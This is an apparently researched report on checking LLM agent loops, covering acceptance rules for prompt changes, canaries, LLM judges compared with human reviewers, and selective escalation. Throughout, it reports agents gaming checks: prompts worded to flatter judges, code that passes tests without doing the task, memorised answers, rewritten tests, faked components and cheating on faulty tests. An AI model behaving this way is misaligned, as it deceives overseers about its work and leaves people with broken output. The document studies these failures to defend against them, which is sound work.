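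Isolating the agent can also cause errors. One prompt began with an instruction to read a reference file, and when the agent had no file tools, four cases timed out. Adding an instruction to skip the file fixed two of them. The other two passed only after the new instruction was moved above the old one and explicitly given priority. A score from a stripped-down workspace can therefore be too low if the agent cannot do the task there.

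Wahi then divides the work of changing a prompt among four roles:

| Role | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Explains why cases failed | Write prompt text |
| Optimizer | Drafts a change | Run tests or apply the change |
| Teacher | Approves or rejects the draft | Write or apply a change |
| Orchestrator | Runs the checks and tests, and applies changes | Apply a change that failed a check or that the Teacher rejected |

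The Teacher, the judge in this design, assesses whether a new rule would hold for cases outside the suite, which code cannot decide. Suppose the optimiser adds a maximum contract length of 24 months. The rule is sound if the limit comes from a published standard, but the same rule is overfitted to the suite if the optimiser inferred the limit because three failing cases happened to be longer.

The Teacher also looks for passages of about ten words copied from a test case. A language model is an odd choice for this check because a few lines of code could find every exact copy.

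### The acceptance rule

Let *S* be the current prompt, *p* a proposed change and *S* ⊕ *p* the prompt with the change applied. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves, and *R* is the pass rate on the training cases, which are the ones the loop may learn from. The rule has two steps:

```
apply the change if   M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1
keep it if            R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)
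```

In the first line, a 0 for either *M* (the mechanical checks) or *T* (the Teacher's approval) is a veto that the other cannot override. The second line reverses any applied change that lowers the measured pass rate.

Each change must pass four mechanical checks. It may add at most one example and edit at most two instructions, or five if the Critic has called for a restructuring. It may not include instructions to open files, browse or run commands. The changed prompt must also still load correctly and specify the same output format, which would have blocked the placeholder.

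Suppose a suite has 40 cases, 32 for training and eight held out. The current prompt passes 24 of the 32, or 75%, and the Critic finds that it misses automatic renewals. The Optimizer adds a rule about renewals and an instruction to open the company's policy file. File instructions are banned, so *M* is set to 0 and the draft goes back with the reason before the Teacher sees it. The second draft omits that instruction and passes the checks, and the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator applies it and reruns the suite, but only 22 cases pass because the model now flags harmless renewals.

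The Critic studies the newly failed cases, and the Optimizer narrows the rule. The new version goes through the mechanical checks and the Teacher again, then passes 26 of 32 cases, so the system keeps the change. Each kind of retry is limited to three attempts, after which the system restores the last good prompt.

The order also reduces token use. In a run on the 100-case suite, the mechanical checks used no tokens, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000, and testing the prompt used about 45 million.

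*R* is less reliable than the formula suggests. In the two contract suites with free-form answers, an LLM judge decides whether each case passes, and in the compliance suites an LLM grades the explanation. The comparison between two pass rates is deterministic, but many of the verdicts behind them are not. One change wrapped every explanation in terms the judge graded favorably, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while accuracy in finding defects stayed the same. That change easily satisfies the second line of the rule. Deleting the tax rules would also satisfy it, because *R* counts agreement with the labels, including the wrong one.

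### Held-out and planted cases

Before the first edit, the system holds out some cases and never changes the split. None of the three advisory roles has access to these cases, and the Orchestrator receives only their overall pass rate after each round. If the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not, the system issues a warning. In the invented example, a held-out result that stayed at six out of eight after the change would trigger the warning.

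Held-out cases mainly detect memorisation. Wahi explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that new cases graded by the same judge can miss a shortcut that works on every case that judge grades, so detecting it requires a second evaluator. Even a single held-out percentage leaks information about the held-out cases if developers repeatedly use it to decide when to stop, so a final test needs cases that played no part in the loop.

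Canaries are planted cases modelled on the full stop that no honest agent would report. Each suite includes one, with a deliberately absurd official answer. If a run passes it, the system starts an audit before accepting the score. A canary can reveal leaks that nobody anticipated, because the developer does not need to know how the agent obtained the answer. But a pass may also come from a coincidence or a bug, and an agent that cheats selectively could fail the canary and go unnoticed. Canaries should not count towards the quality score, because their "correct" answers are wrong.

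Other researchers plant evidence in similar ways. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in places that an honest agent has no reason to read, and distrusting any score from an agent that reproduces one. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes ImpossibleBench, which makes tests in programming tasks incorrect, so an agent that passes all the tests must have cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants opportunities to cheat that ordinary code can monitor.

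### What the gates stopped

Over about 50 rounds on the ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the model to use tools | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| A run passed a planted case | 1 |

Wahi overstates the total by calling each of these a bad promotion that did not happen. By the report's own account, the loop did promote the placeholder prompt, and only a human audit caught it. Both rejections for too many examples came from a mismatch between two files. The Optimizer followed its instructions, which allowed three examples, but the check allowed only one.

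The strongest argument for measuring results is that six changes lowered pass rates even though the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved them. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher could not predict from the text of a change how the model would behave.

Wahi admits several weaknesses. The Teacher has the same faults as any other LLM judge, and it reads text written to win its approval. During retries, the Optimizer still has the Teacher's earlier objections, so a change that succeeds on the third attempt may be better or may only be more likely to get the Teacher's approval. The check for tool instructions matches known phrases and misses new wording. The limit on edits is loose, since one edit can replace a large block of text and many small edits can add up.

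Deterministic checks can also reject good work. One suite compared the passage an agent quoted with the passage a reviewer had marked, and required the shared words to make up at least half of the distinct words across both. If the reviewer marked 40 distinct words and the agent quoted only the 15 that mattered, the overlap would be 15/40, or 37.5%, and the correct quotation would fail.

### How strong the evidence is

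Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by no more than one case, so chance cannot explain a drop from 47 correct answers to 32. The incidents are enough to show that these failures happen, but not how often, because one author recorded them while doing other work, with a single family of models and mostly one run per measurement.

The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker. Wahi did not run the same loops with the judge in charge for comparison, and gives no count of bad changes that got past every gate. The best evidence that improvements carry over to new cases comes from the 100-case suite, where one run raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two extra cases. Most of the other suites have fewer than 20 cases, too few for Wahi to hold any out.

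Small suites make the second line of the acceptance rule unreliable. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept each version that scored better on a set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Wahi's models and tasks are different, but a gain measured on 17 contracts could be inflated in the same way.

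Wang and Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI*, compared an LLM judge with a deterministic check, which Wahi did not do. Their loop improved a prompt for condensing text, and they planted changes designed to get a judge's approval without improving the prompt. Over three trials, the LLM judge kept 8 of 11 planted changes and never selected the one real improvement. The deterministic check, which looked for required words and rules in the condensed text, kept none of the planted changes and selected the real improvement every time.

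The check was always right largely because it used the same measure that defined which changes were improvements. The judge's result is more informative, but the judge was a 32-billion-parameter model running on a laptop, and flattery should have less effect on a leading model.

### When agents satisfy the tests instead

An agent's flattering description of its work can't change the result of a deterministic check, but the agent can still pass the check without doing the task. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed the tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program calculated each answer on demand.

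Choosing the highest test score can make this worse. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had written a real compiler earlier in the same search that produced the fake one with memorised answers. The real compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the fake because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones. Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

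More tests do not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Even one sentence telling agents how their work is accepted can encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. Agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 without that sentence. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, even after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

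Forbidding an agent to cheat helps only partly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that had to set up software and sometimes faked missing components to pass the checks. An explicit ban reduced the faking but did not end it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted.

Tests also leave out much of what people want from code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't respond to comments, so current agents in a loop may do better.

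Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects can reject valid solutions, because the projects' developers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

The objection is right about both gaming and coverage, so code alone should not decide when the loop stops. But that is not a reason to let the judge decide alone. The two kinds of check have different weaknesses, and a cheat that passes a test may be obvious to a reader. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, all written solely to pass the faulty test. Zhao and colleagues also cite *EvilGenie*'s finding that LLM judges detected cheating better than held-out tests did. A rule that requires both approvals can catch cheats that one check misses, but it also produces more false rejects.

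But the reviewer did not end the cheating. Of 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 still cheated. In another of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. After catching a cheat, a loop should therefore probably restart the worker in a fresh context that leaves out the offending draft.

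The worker must also be unable to change the checks. Gibbs (2026), in an article on loop engineering, points out that a test suite can pass because an agent rewrote the tests to match its code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that finds the official solution on the internet and submits it. Isolating the worker prevents both, but a research agent needs internet access.

### Code and judge on the market brief

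Most of the brief's criteria have a part that code can settle and a part that requires reading:

| Requirement | Code checks | The judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Each address opens | – |
| Quotations | The exact words are on the page | Whether they support the claim |
| Figures | Each number is in its quotation, and the sums are right | Whether the number measures what the brief says |
| Operator's result | The document is an annual or quarterly report, and no later one exists | Whether the brief reports the right profit or loss |
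| Form | At most six sources, one page, and a source for each footnote | Whether any factual claim lacks a footnote |
| Coverage and reasoning | – | Whether the brief covers each topic and its conclusions follow |

The loop accepts a draft only if all the code checks pass and the judge approves:

```
accept = links × quotations × figures × filing × form × judge
```

Each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The code runs first because it takes almost no compute, and the judge reads only drafts that have passed its checks.

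In Nowicki and Bhat's run, this rule would have caught the faults that the judge missed. The SEC lists every company's filings by date and document type. A short program could have used that list to reject the news article, the press release, and the 2024 accounts, which a later report had followed. Its first message could have named the right document, which might have saved two rounds. The check on figures would also have rejected the quotation that was only a table heading.

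The judge guards against the easiest ways to get around the code checks. A worker that cannot support its figure for demand charges could delete the figure and pass every code check, but the judge would then find that the topic isn't covered. A worker could instead quote a page where "$20 per kilowatt" refers to factories in another state. The number would match the quotation, and only a reader, such as the judge, would notice that the quotation is about something else.

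The code needs a third result, besides pass and fail, for pages it cannot check. Many websites block automated requests, so a working link may look dead. Counting such a link as a fail would send a good brief back, and counting it as a pass would repeat the mistake of the program that filled in a 3. The loop should record the link as unchecked and not accept the brief until a person or another method has opened the link. The code should also fetch each page itself, because the worker could alter a saved copy.

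The brief has no equivalent of *R*, the gate that stopped six bad changes in Wahi's system. A company that regularly orders such briefs could build one from past work by keeping 20 or 30 old assignments with an analyst's corrections and running the loop on them whenever it changes the rubric, the judge or the worker. This tests the loop, but the code and the judge still have to check each new brief.

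A planted value is an easy way to check whether the worker has read the judge's private notes. If the notes include an invented break-even utilisation of 31.7%, which appears in no public source, a program can search each draft for that number. A match would suggest that the worker has read the notes, and the loop should stop for an investigation, whatever the judge's score.

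## Human reviewers compared with the judge

A person can also decide when the loop stops. The analyst who ordered the charging brief knows why the company wants it, and may never have put that reason in the rubric. For example, the company may be considering an investment in one particular operator. The analyst also has to answer for a wrong figure, which a language model cannot do. But a judge returns its verdict within minutes, at any hour.

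### Where a person can enter the loop

The two can also share the work. Suppose a company orders 100 briefs and each takes three rounds:

| Arrangement | What the person decides | Drafts to read |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every round | Whether each draft needs another revision | 300 |
| Approve the final draft | Whether to release a draft that the judge has accepted | 100 |
| Handle doubtful cases | Whether to accept a draft when the judge is unsure | 20, if the judge is unsure about a fifth of the briefs |
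| Audit a sample | Whether the loop's verdicts still deserve trust | 10, if the sample is a tenth of the briefs |

An analyst who reads every draft can correct a misunderstanding before the worker builds on it, but the loop has to wait for each review. Nowicki and Bhat's loop produced three drafts in 13 minutes. If an analyst took two hours to respond to each draft, the same run would last more than six hours.

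When human reviewers give only final approval, the loop waits for them only once. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a coding agent whose patches must fix the broken test, satisfy an LLM judge and pass the automated build before the team that owns the test reviews them. The reviewers can catch bad patches that the judge accepted, but they can't rescue good patches that it rejected because they never see them.

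Sending only doubtful cases to a person works if the judge can flag its likely errors. An audit doesn't delay the briefs, but it may catch a bad one only after the company has used it.

### How often people agree

A judge's rate of agreement with one expert means little without knowing how often two experts agree. On specific criteria, the two rates can be almost the same. For *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two people checked 28 answers against a total of 852 criteria. They agreed on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single LLM verdict agreed with one of them on an average of 89.9%. Where the two people agreed, the majority of nine LLM verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time.

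*HealthAdminBench* (2026) found that people agreed with the judge as often as they agreed with each other, 93.3% of the time. Both were judging whether an agent had completed steps in healthcare administration. The sample had only 60 steps, so the true rate of agreement between people could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

People disagree much more about work that calls for an overall grade. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest grades reviewers gave the same answer differed by 23.9 raw points on average. The LLM judge differed from the reviewers' average grade by 10.8 points. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a range is always wider than the typical distance from the middle. *BenGER* therefore also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer, using one expert's grades as the standard. The judge could replace a reviewer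 for answers written by people, but not for answers written by language models, which are the only kind it would grade in an agent loop.

In *JudgeProfile* (2026), human raters agreed on 92% of comparisons of a single attribute but on only 62% of overall preferences. The 62% is lower than it would be for ordinary work, because most of the cases had known disagreement. The raters apparently saw much the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently, which may help explain why overall verdicts differ. Two analysts could likewise agree that a brief has strong sources and a thin section on subsidies but disagree about whether it is finished, and the person who ordered it has the best claim to decide.

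### The rice-advice study

Most comparisons of human reviewers and LLM judges use unrelated answers to many questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues had both score successive versions of the same advice, which is much closer to the decision in an agent loop.

The worker, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote recommendations for rice farmers in Fukushima, Japan. It started from a chart of the factors that influenced a statistical model's yield predictions for 28 fields. In each of ten revisions, it looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code to analyse the farm's data further, and rewrote the advice using the results. Including the first draft, there were 11 versions, numbered 0 to 10. No judge commented on the drafts along the way, so any decline in quality came from the revision itself, not from attempts to satisfy a judge.

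Twelve crop scientists with doctorates and 14 LLM judges from five companies then scored every version from 1 to 7 on seven criteria: clarity, conciseness, specificity, practicality, relevance to the farm, attention to cost, and scientific credibility. Each of them saw the versions in random order, without the round numbers. The average scores were:

| | Round 0 | Highest score | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
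| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (round 3) | 2.64 |
| LLM judges | 4.78 | 6.21 (round 4) | 5.18 |

The early improvement is visible in the text. In round 0, the advice was to use shallow flooding in hot periods, with no depth given. In round 3, it was to keep the water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods and to protect the crop if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. Later rounds added economic simulations and risk analyses, and the advice became longer and less practical.

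Both groups gave the later rounds higher scores for attention to cost, although the data contained no economic information. The criterion was whether the advice addressed costs and returns, and the later versions did so at length. Experts who apply such a criterion as written can reward unsupported text, just as a judge does.

The judges' scores were higher than the experts' on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average. Absolute agreement was therefore poor, with a concordance of at most 0.38. The two groups ranked the rounds much more similarly, with correlations from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 11 rounds. For the average score, the correlation was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.94.

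A fixed passing score would have worked badly here. With a threshold of 5 on the judges' average, the loop would have rejected round 0 (4.78) and accepted round 10 (5.18), although the experts rated round 10 a full point below round 0.

Correcting for the judges' general leniency would not solve this. Subtracting their average excess of 1.8 points gives round 0 a score of 2.98 and round 10 a score of 3.38, which is still the wrong order. The excess was 1.10 points in round 0 and 2.54 in round 10, so the judges were most lenient with the most revised version. Their scores did fall after the peak, but only by about 1 point, while the experts' scores fell by 2.3.

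The judges were more useful for locating the best round. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared when the judges' combined scores and the experts' scores peaked on each of seven criteria and on the average. The peaks were within one round of each other in all eight comparisons.

Single judges varied widely in how often they came within one round of the experts' peak. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best, succeeding on seven of the eight series (87.5%). Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did worst, succeeding on one (12.5%). Picking one of the 11 rounds at random would usually give about a 27% chance of coming that close, so Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than guessing. Self-preference could explain this, but one model's scores for one set of advice are not enough to establish the cause.

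### A stopping procedure with screened judges

Yamaguchi and colleagues turn these results into a procedure. Experts first score every round of a pilot run. The developer then has several candidate judges, none from the worker's own model family, score the same drafts on the same criteria, and keeps those whose scores peak within one round of the experts' scores. In later runs, the loop ends when the remaining judges' best score stops rising, and experts read only the draft with that score before anyone uses it.

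The pilot in this study took 132 expert readings, 12 for each of 11 versions. Each later run needs one reading per expert instead of 11. A company that orders briefs every week could soon save as many readings as the pilot took, but for a single brief it would be simpler to have the analyst read the drafts.

The researchers describe the procedure as guidance from a single case study, not a validated algorithm. They used one worker model and data from one farm, no farmer tried the advice, and they did not test the selected judges on a second run. The best of the 14 judges was picked using eight related series, so its result is probably partly luck, and it can be expected to do somewhat worse next time. Developers could measure the drop with a second expert-scored run.

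Experts who read only the chosen draft can reject it if it is bad, but they can't tell whether an earlier draft was better. Giving them the drafts from the neighbouring rounds as well, in random order, would take little extra time and would check the judges' choice directly.

### Maintainers and agent-written code

METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written patches that pass automated tests, but this figure depends on how consistent the maintainers are. To measure their consistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the merged ones.

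METR therefore treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate any author could expect and divides agents' rates by it, so it would report a 34% rate as 50%. Without this adjustment, maintainers accepted only about a third to a half of the agents' passing patches.

The maintainers reviewed old problems without the projects' usual automated tests, and a project's standards may change, so these results don't mean that maintainers make a mistake in a third of their reviews. They also rated about 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections concerned finishing touches. But a loop turns each review into a yes or a no, and the answer for borderline work depends partly on who reviews it and when.

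An LLM judge can be more repeatable than human reviewers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge ruled eight times on each of 774 records of agents' work, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. The task was narrower than reviewing a patch, though, and verdicts that agree can still be wrong.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not solve the problem. A rubric can cover a project's style rules if someone writes them down. The tests had not caught the more serious faults, which the maintainers found by reading the code and using their knowledge of the project.

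Maintainers also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agent-written fixes that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement by the paper's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. Tests accompanied 28 of the fixes, but in 17 cases they also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. People and models are both poor at judging code's speed by reading it, and a timing test would have served both better. Similarly, an analyst who approves the charging brief without opening its sources can't know whether the quotations are real.

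### Review capacity

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. The study ran from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Review changed as follows:

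| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, roughly three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. This could reflect fatigue, lack of time or justified trust in the automated reviews, but the figures don't show which. A reviewer may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

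The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and provide little information about how easy the code will be to maintain.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developers, so even one human approval per change had become a bottleneck. A loop that requires approval in every round needs several times as many reviews for the same number of finished drafts. Unless the work is rare or the stakes are high, reviewers will probably start approving drafts quickly to keep up with the queue, and the company would then be paying for reviews that catch few problems.

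### Deference to polish and to earlier verdicts

People used to have some reason to trust a well-written document, because writing it took effort. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of scientific papers treated length and polish as signs of careful work, and that AI has made both worthless as evidence. Kostakos proposes that reviewers largely ignore the writing. That would be too strict for a market brief, which has to be readable, but an analyst could check the figures and sources before reading the text.

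A reviewer's expectations also matter. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. In a loop where a human reviewer gives final approval, the judge's acceptance creates such an expectation. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a "Rubber-Stamp Effect", in which people under time pressure tend to believe an AI's proposed verdict instead of examining it.

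In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked the figures in briefs less often when their instructions gave a lower error rate. When the instructions correctly put the error rate at 30%, the reviewers looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put it at 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewers had a prompt to follow and were probably language models, so people might check more or less often.

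Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing it, so they missed errors only when they hadn't looked up such a line. Skipping the checks saved 21 minutes per draft, but each missed error led to a loss of 600 minutes, making the expected loss 135 minutes per draft.

The software repair system described earlier gives its reviewers the passing test results along with the patch, partly to increase their confidence in the code. The results are useful, but they may also lead a reviewer to look less closely at what the tests do not cover. A safer message would list what nobody has checked yet. For the charging brief, it might say that code has confirmed the wording of every quotation but no person has compared the figures with the sources.

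*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing an earlier score makes an LLM judge less independent, much as an arbitrary number influences people's estimates. A warning may not be enough. In a study of LLM code reviewers cited in *Counting the Bandages*, removing misleading information restored their ability to find faults, but a warning did not. A loop should therefore hide the previous round's score from the judge, and hide the judge's score from the analyst until the analyst has reached a verdict.

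The drawback of hiding the verdict is that the analyst has to do the whole review without help. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation* recommends a different division of work, in which people decide what information matters and the model only looks for it in the output. A good rubric divides the work in a similar way. The paper also notes that people refine their standards as they work, which makes their labels less consistent. For a stop decision, refining the standards can be useful, because an analyst who notices a missing criterion, such as the one-page limit, can add it to the rubric for every later brief.

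### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

Under selective escalation, the judge rules on the cases where it is likely to agree with people and passes the rest on. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version with a statistical guarantee for comparisons of two answers. The judge rules only if its confidence is at least λ, and the method chooses λ so that

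```
P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ target
```

The method sets its confidence threshold, λ, with about 500 human-labelled comparisons, using the same kind of step-by-step test as Kotte's procedure for passing scores. To estimate confidence, it prompts the judge several times with different examples of human preferences, to simulate several voters. Confidence is high when the simulated voters agree. If a cheap model is not confident enough, a stronger one tries. If no model is confident enough, the case is left open for a person.

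On a set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 78.5% of the time when it had to judge every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the selective system judged 63.2% of the cases and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. People would have had to judge the other 36.8%.

The cases the judge escalates are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human opinions on each case. On average, 90.2% of people agreed with the majority when the judge was confident, and 81.5% did when it was not. A single reviewer's answer to an escalated case therefore deserves less trust than usual, and it makes sense to send the case to whoever ordered the work.

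The share of cases that a judge can settle depends heavily on the task. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, asked each judge to compare two answers in both orders and averaged the results, so that a judge that simply favoured the first answer would appear unsure. With a limit of 10% errors among the accepted verdicts, the judges ruled on these shares of three sets of comparisons:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
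|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average error rate was below 10% in all 12 cases. Under a stricter limit of 5%, the largest judge could decide only 7.2% of the MT-Bench comparisons. These models are old and small by late-2026 standards, and current ones should be able to decide more comparisons at the same error rate.

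Badshah and colleagues tested a simple cut-off without calibration, such as escalating whenever the judge is less than 90% confident. It exceeded the 10% error limit in 11 of the 12 cases, with error rates of up to 25%. Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number was even less useful, because those numbers separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. It is unclear whether automated judges can recognise when they lack a basis for a reliable verdict, according to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026).

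The *SCOPE* method is also limited in a loop because it covers choices between two answers, not rubric scores, and needs the probabilities behind the judge's answer, which many commercial models do not provide. Like the guarantees for passing scores, it may fail on drafts that differ from the labelled ones, such as those a worker has revised to satisfy the judge.

Choosing the best of many drafts is harder still. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that a judge's confidence predicted human agreement less well as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20. In their method, the judge first makes a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, and chooses from it only if it is confident. If the shortlist misses the preferred answer at most 10% of the time and the choice from it is wrong at most 10% of the time, the guaranteed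 agreement is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In a loop with many rounds, the shortlist is useful even when the judge can't decide, because the analyst has three drafts to read instead of twenty.

Meta uses selective escalation in RADAR, a code review system described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Its LLM reviewer accepts a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code. Any sign of risk, such as a possible security flaw, rules out automatic acceptance.

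The LLM's confidence is only one of several conditions. A separate model estimates the risk that a change will cause a failure, and deterministic checks must pass. An automated source of changes must also have a clean record over the previous 60 days. For code that engineers write, Meta always requires a human reviewer in some areas, including code subject to US financial-reporting law, because it wants a person to be accountable there however accurate the model is.

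Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR selects the safest changes and leaves the risky ones to people, so we would expect lower rates even if the LLM's review added nothing. The comparison therefore does not show that the LLM reviews better than people do, but it does show that a company can relieve its reviewers of a lot of routine work without an obvious increase in failures.

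### Auditing what nobody escalates

Escalation sends human reviewers the drafts that the judge rates with low confidence. To catch drafts that the judge has confidently accepted by mistake, they also need to audit a random sample of the accepted ones. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 60 consecutive audits without an error to justify skipping human review, if the company can tolerate errors in 5% of its briefs. The same calculation is used to limit a judge's false accept rate. A company that orders 100 briefs a year and audits a tenth of them would take six years to reach 60, so it would do better to have an analyst check each of the first 60 accepted briefs and then begin sampling.

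The audits have to cover the kind of work the judge will later accept. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on 292 human-labelled results from existing tools for combining conflicting versions of code. The judge accepted no bad results but rejected more than a third of the good ones. When it then graded solutions written by a language model, it accepted four of the five that failed a deterministic check of the code's structure.
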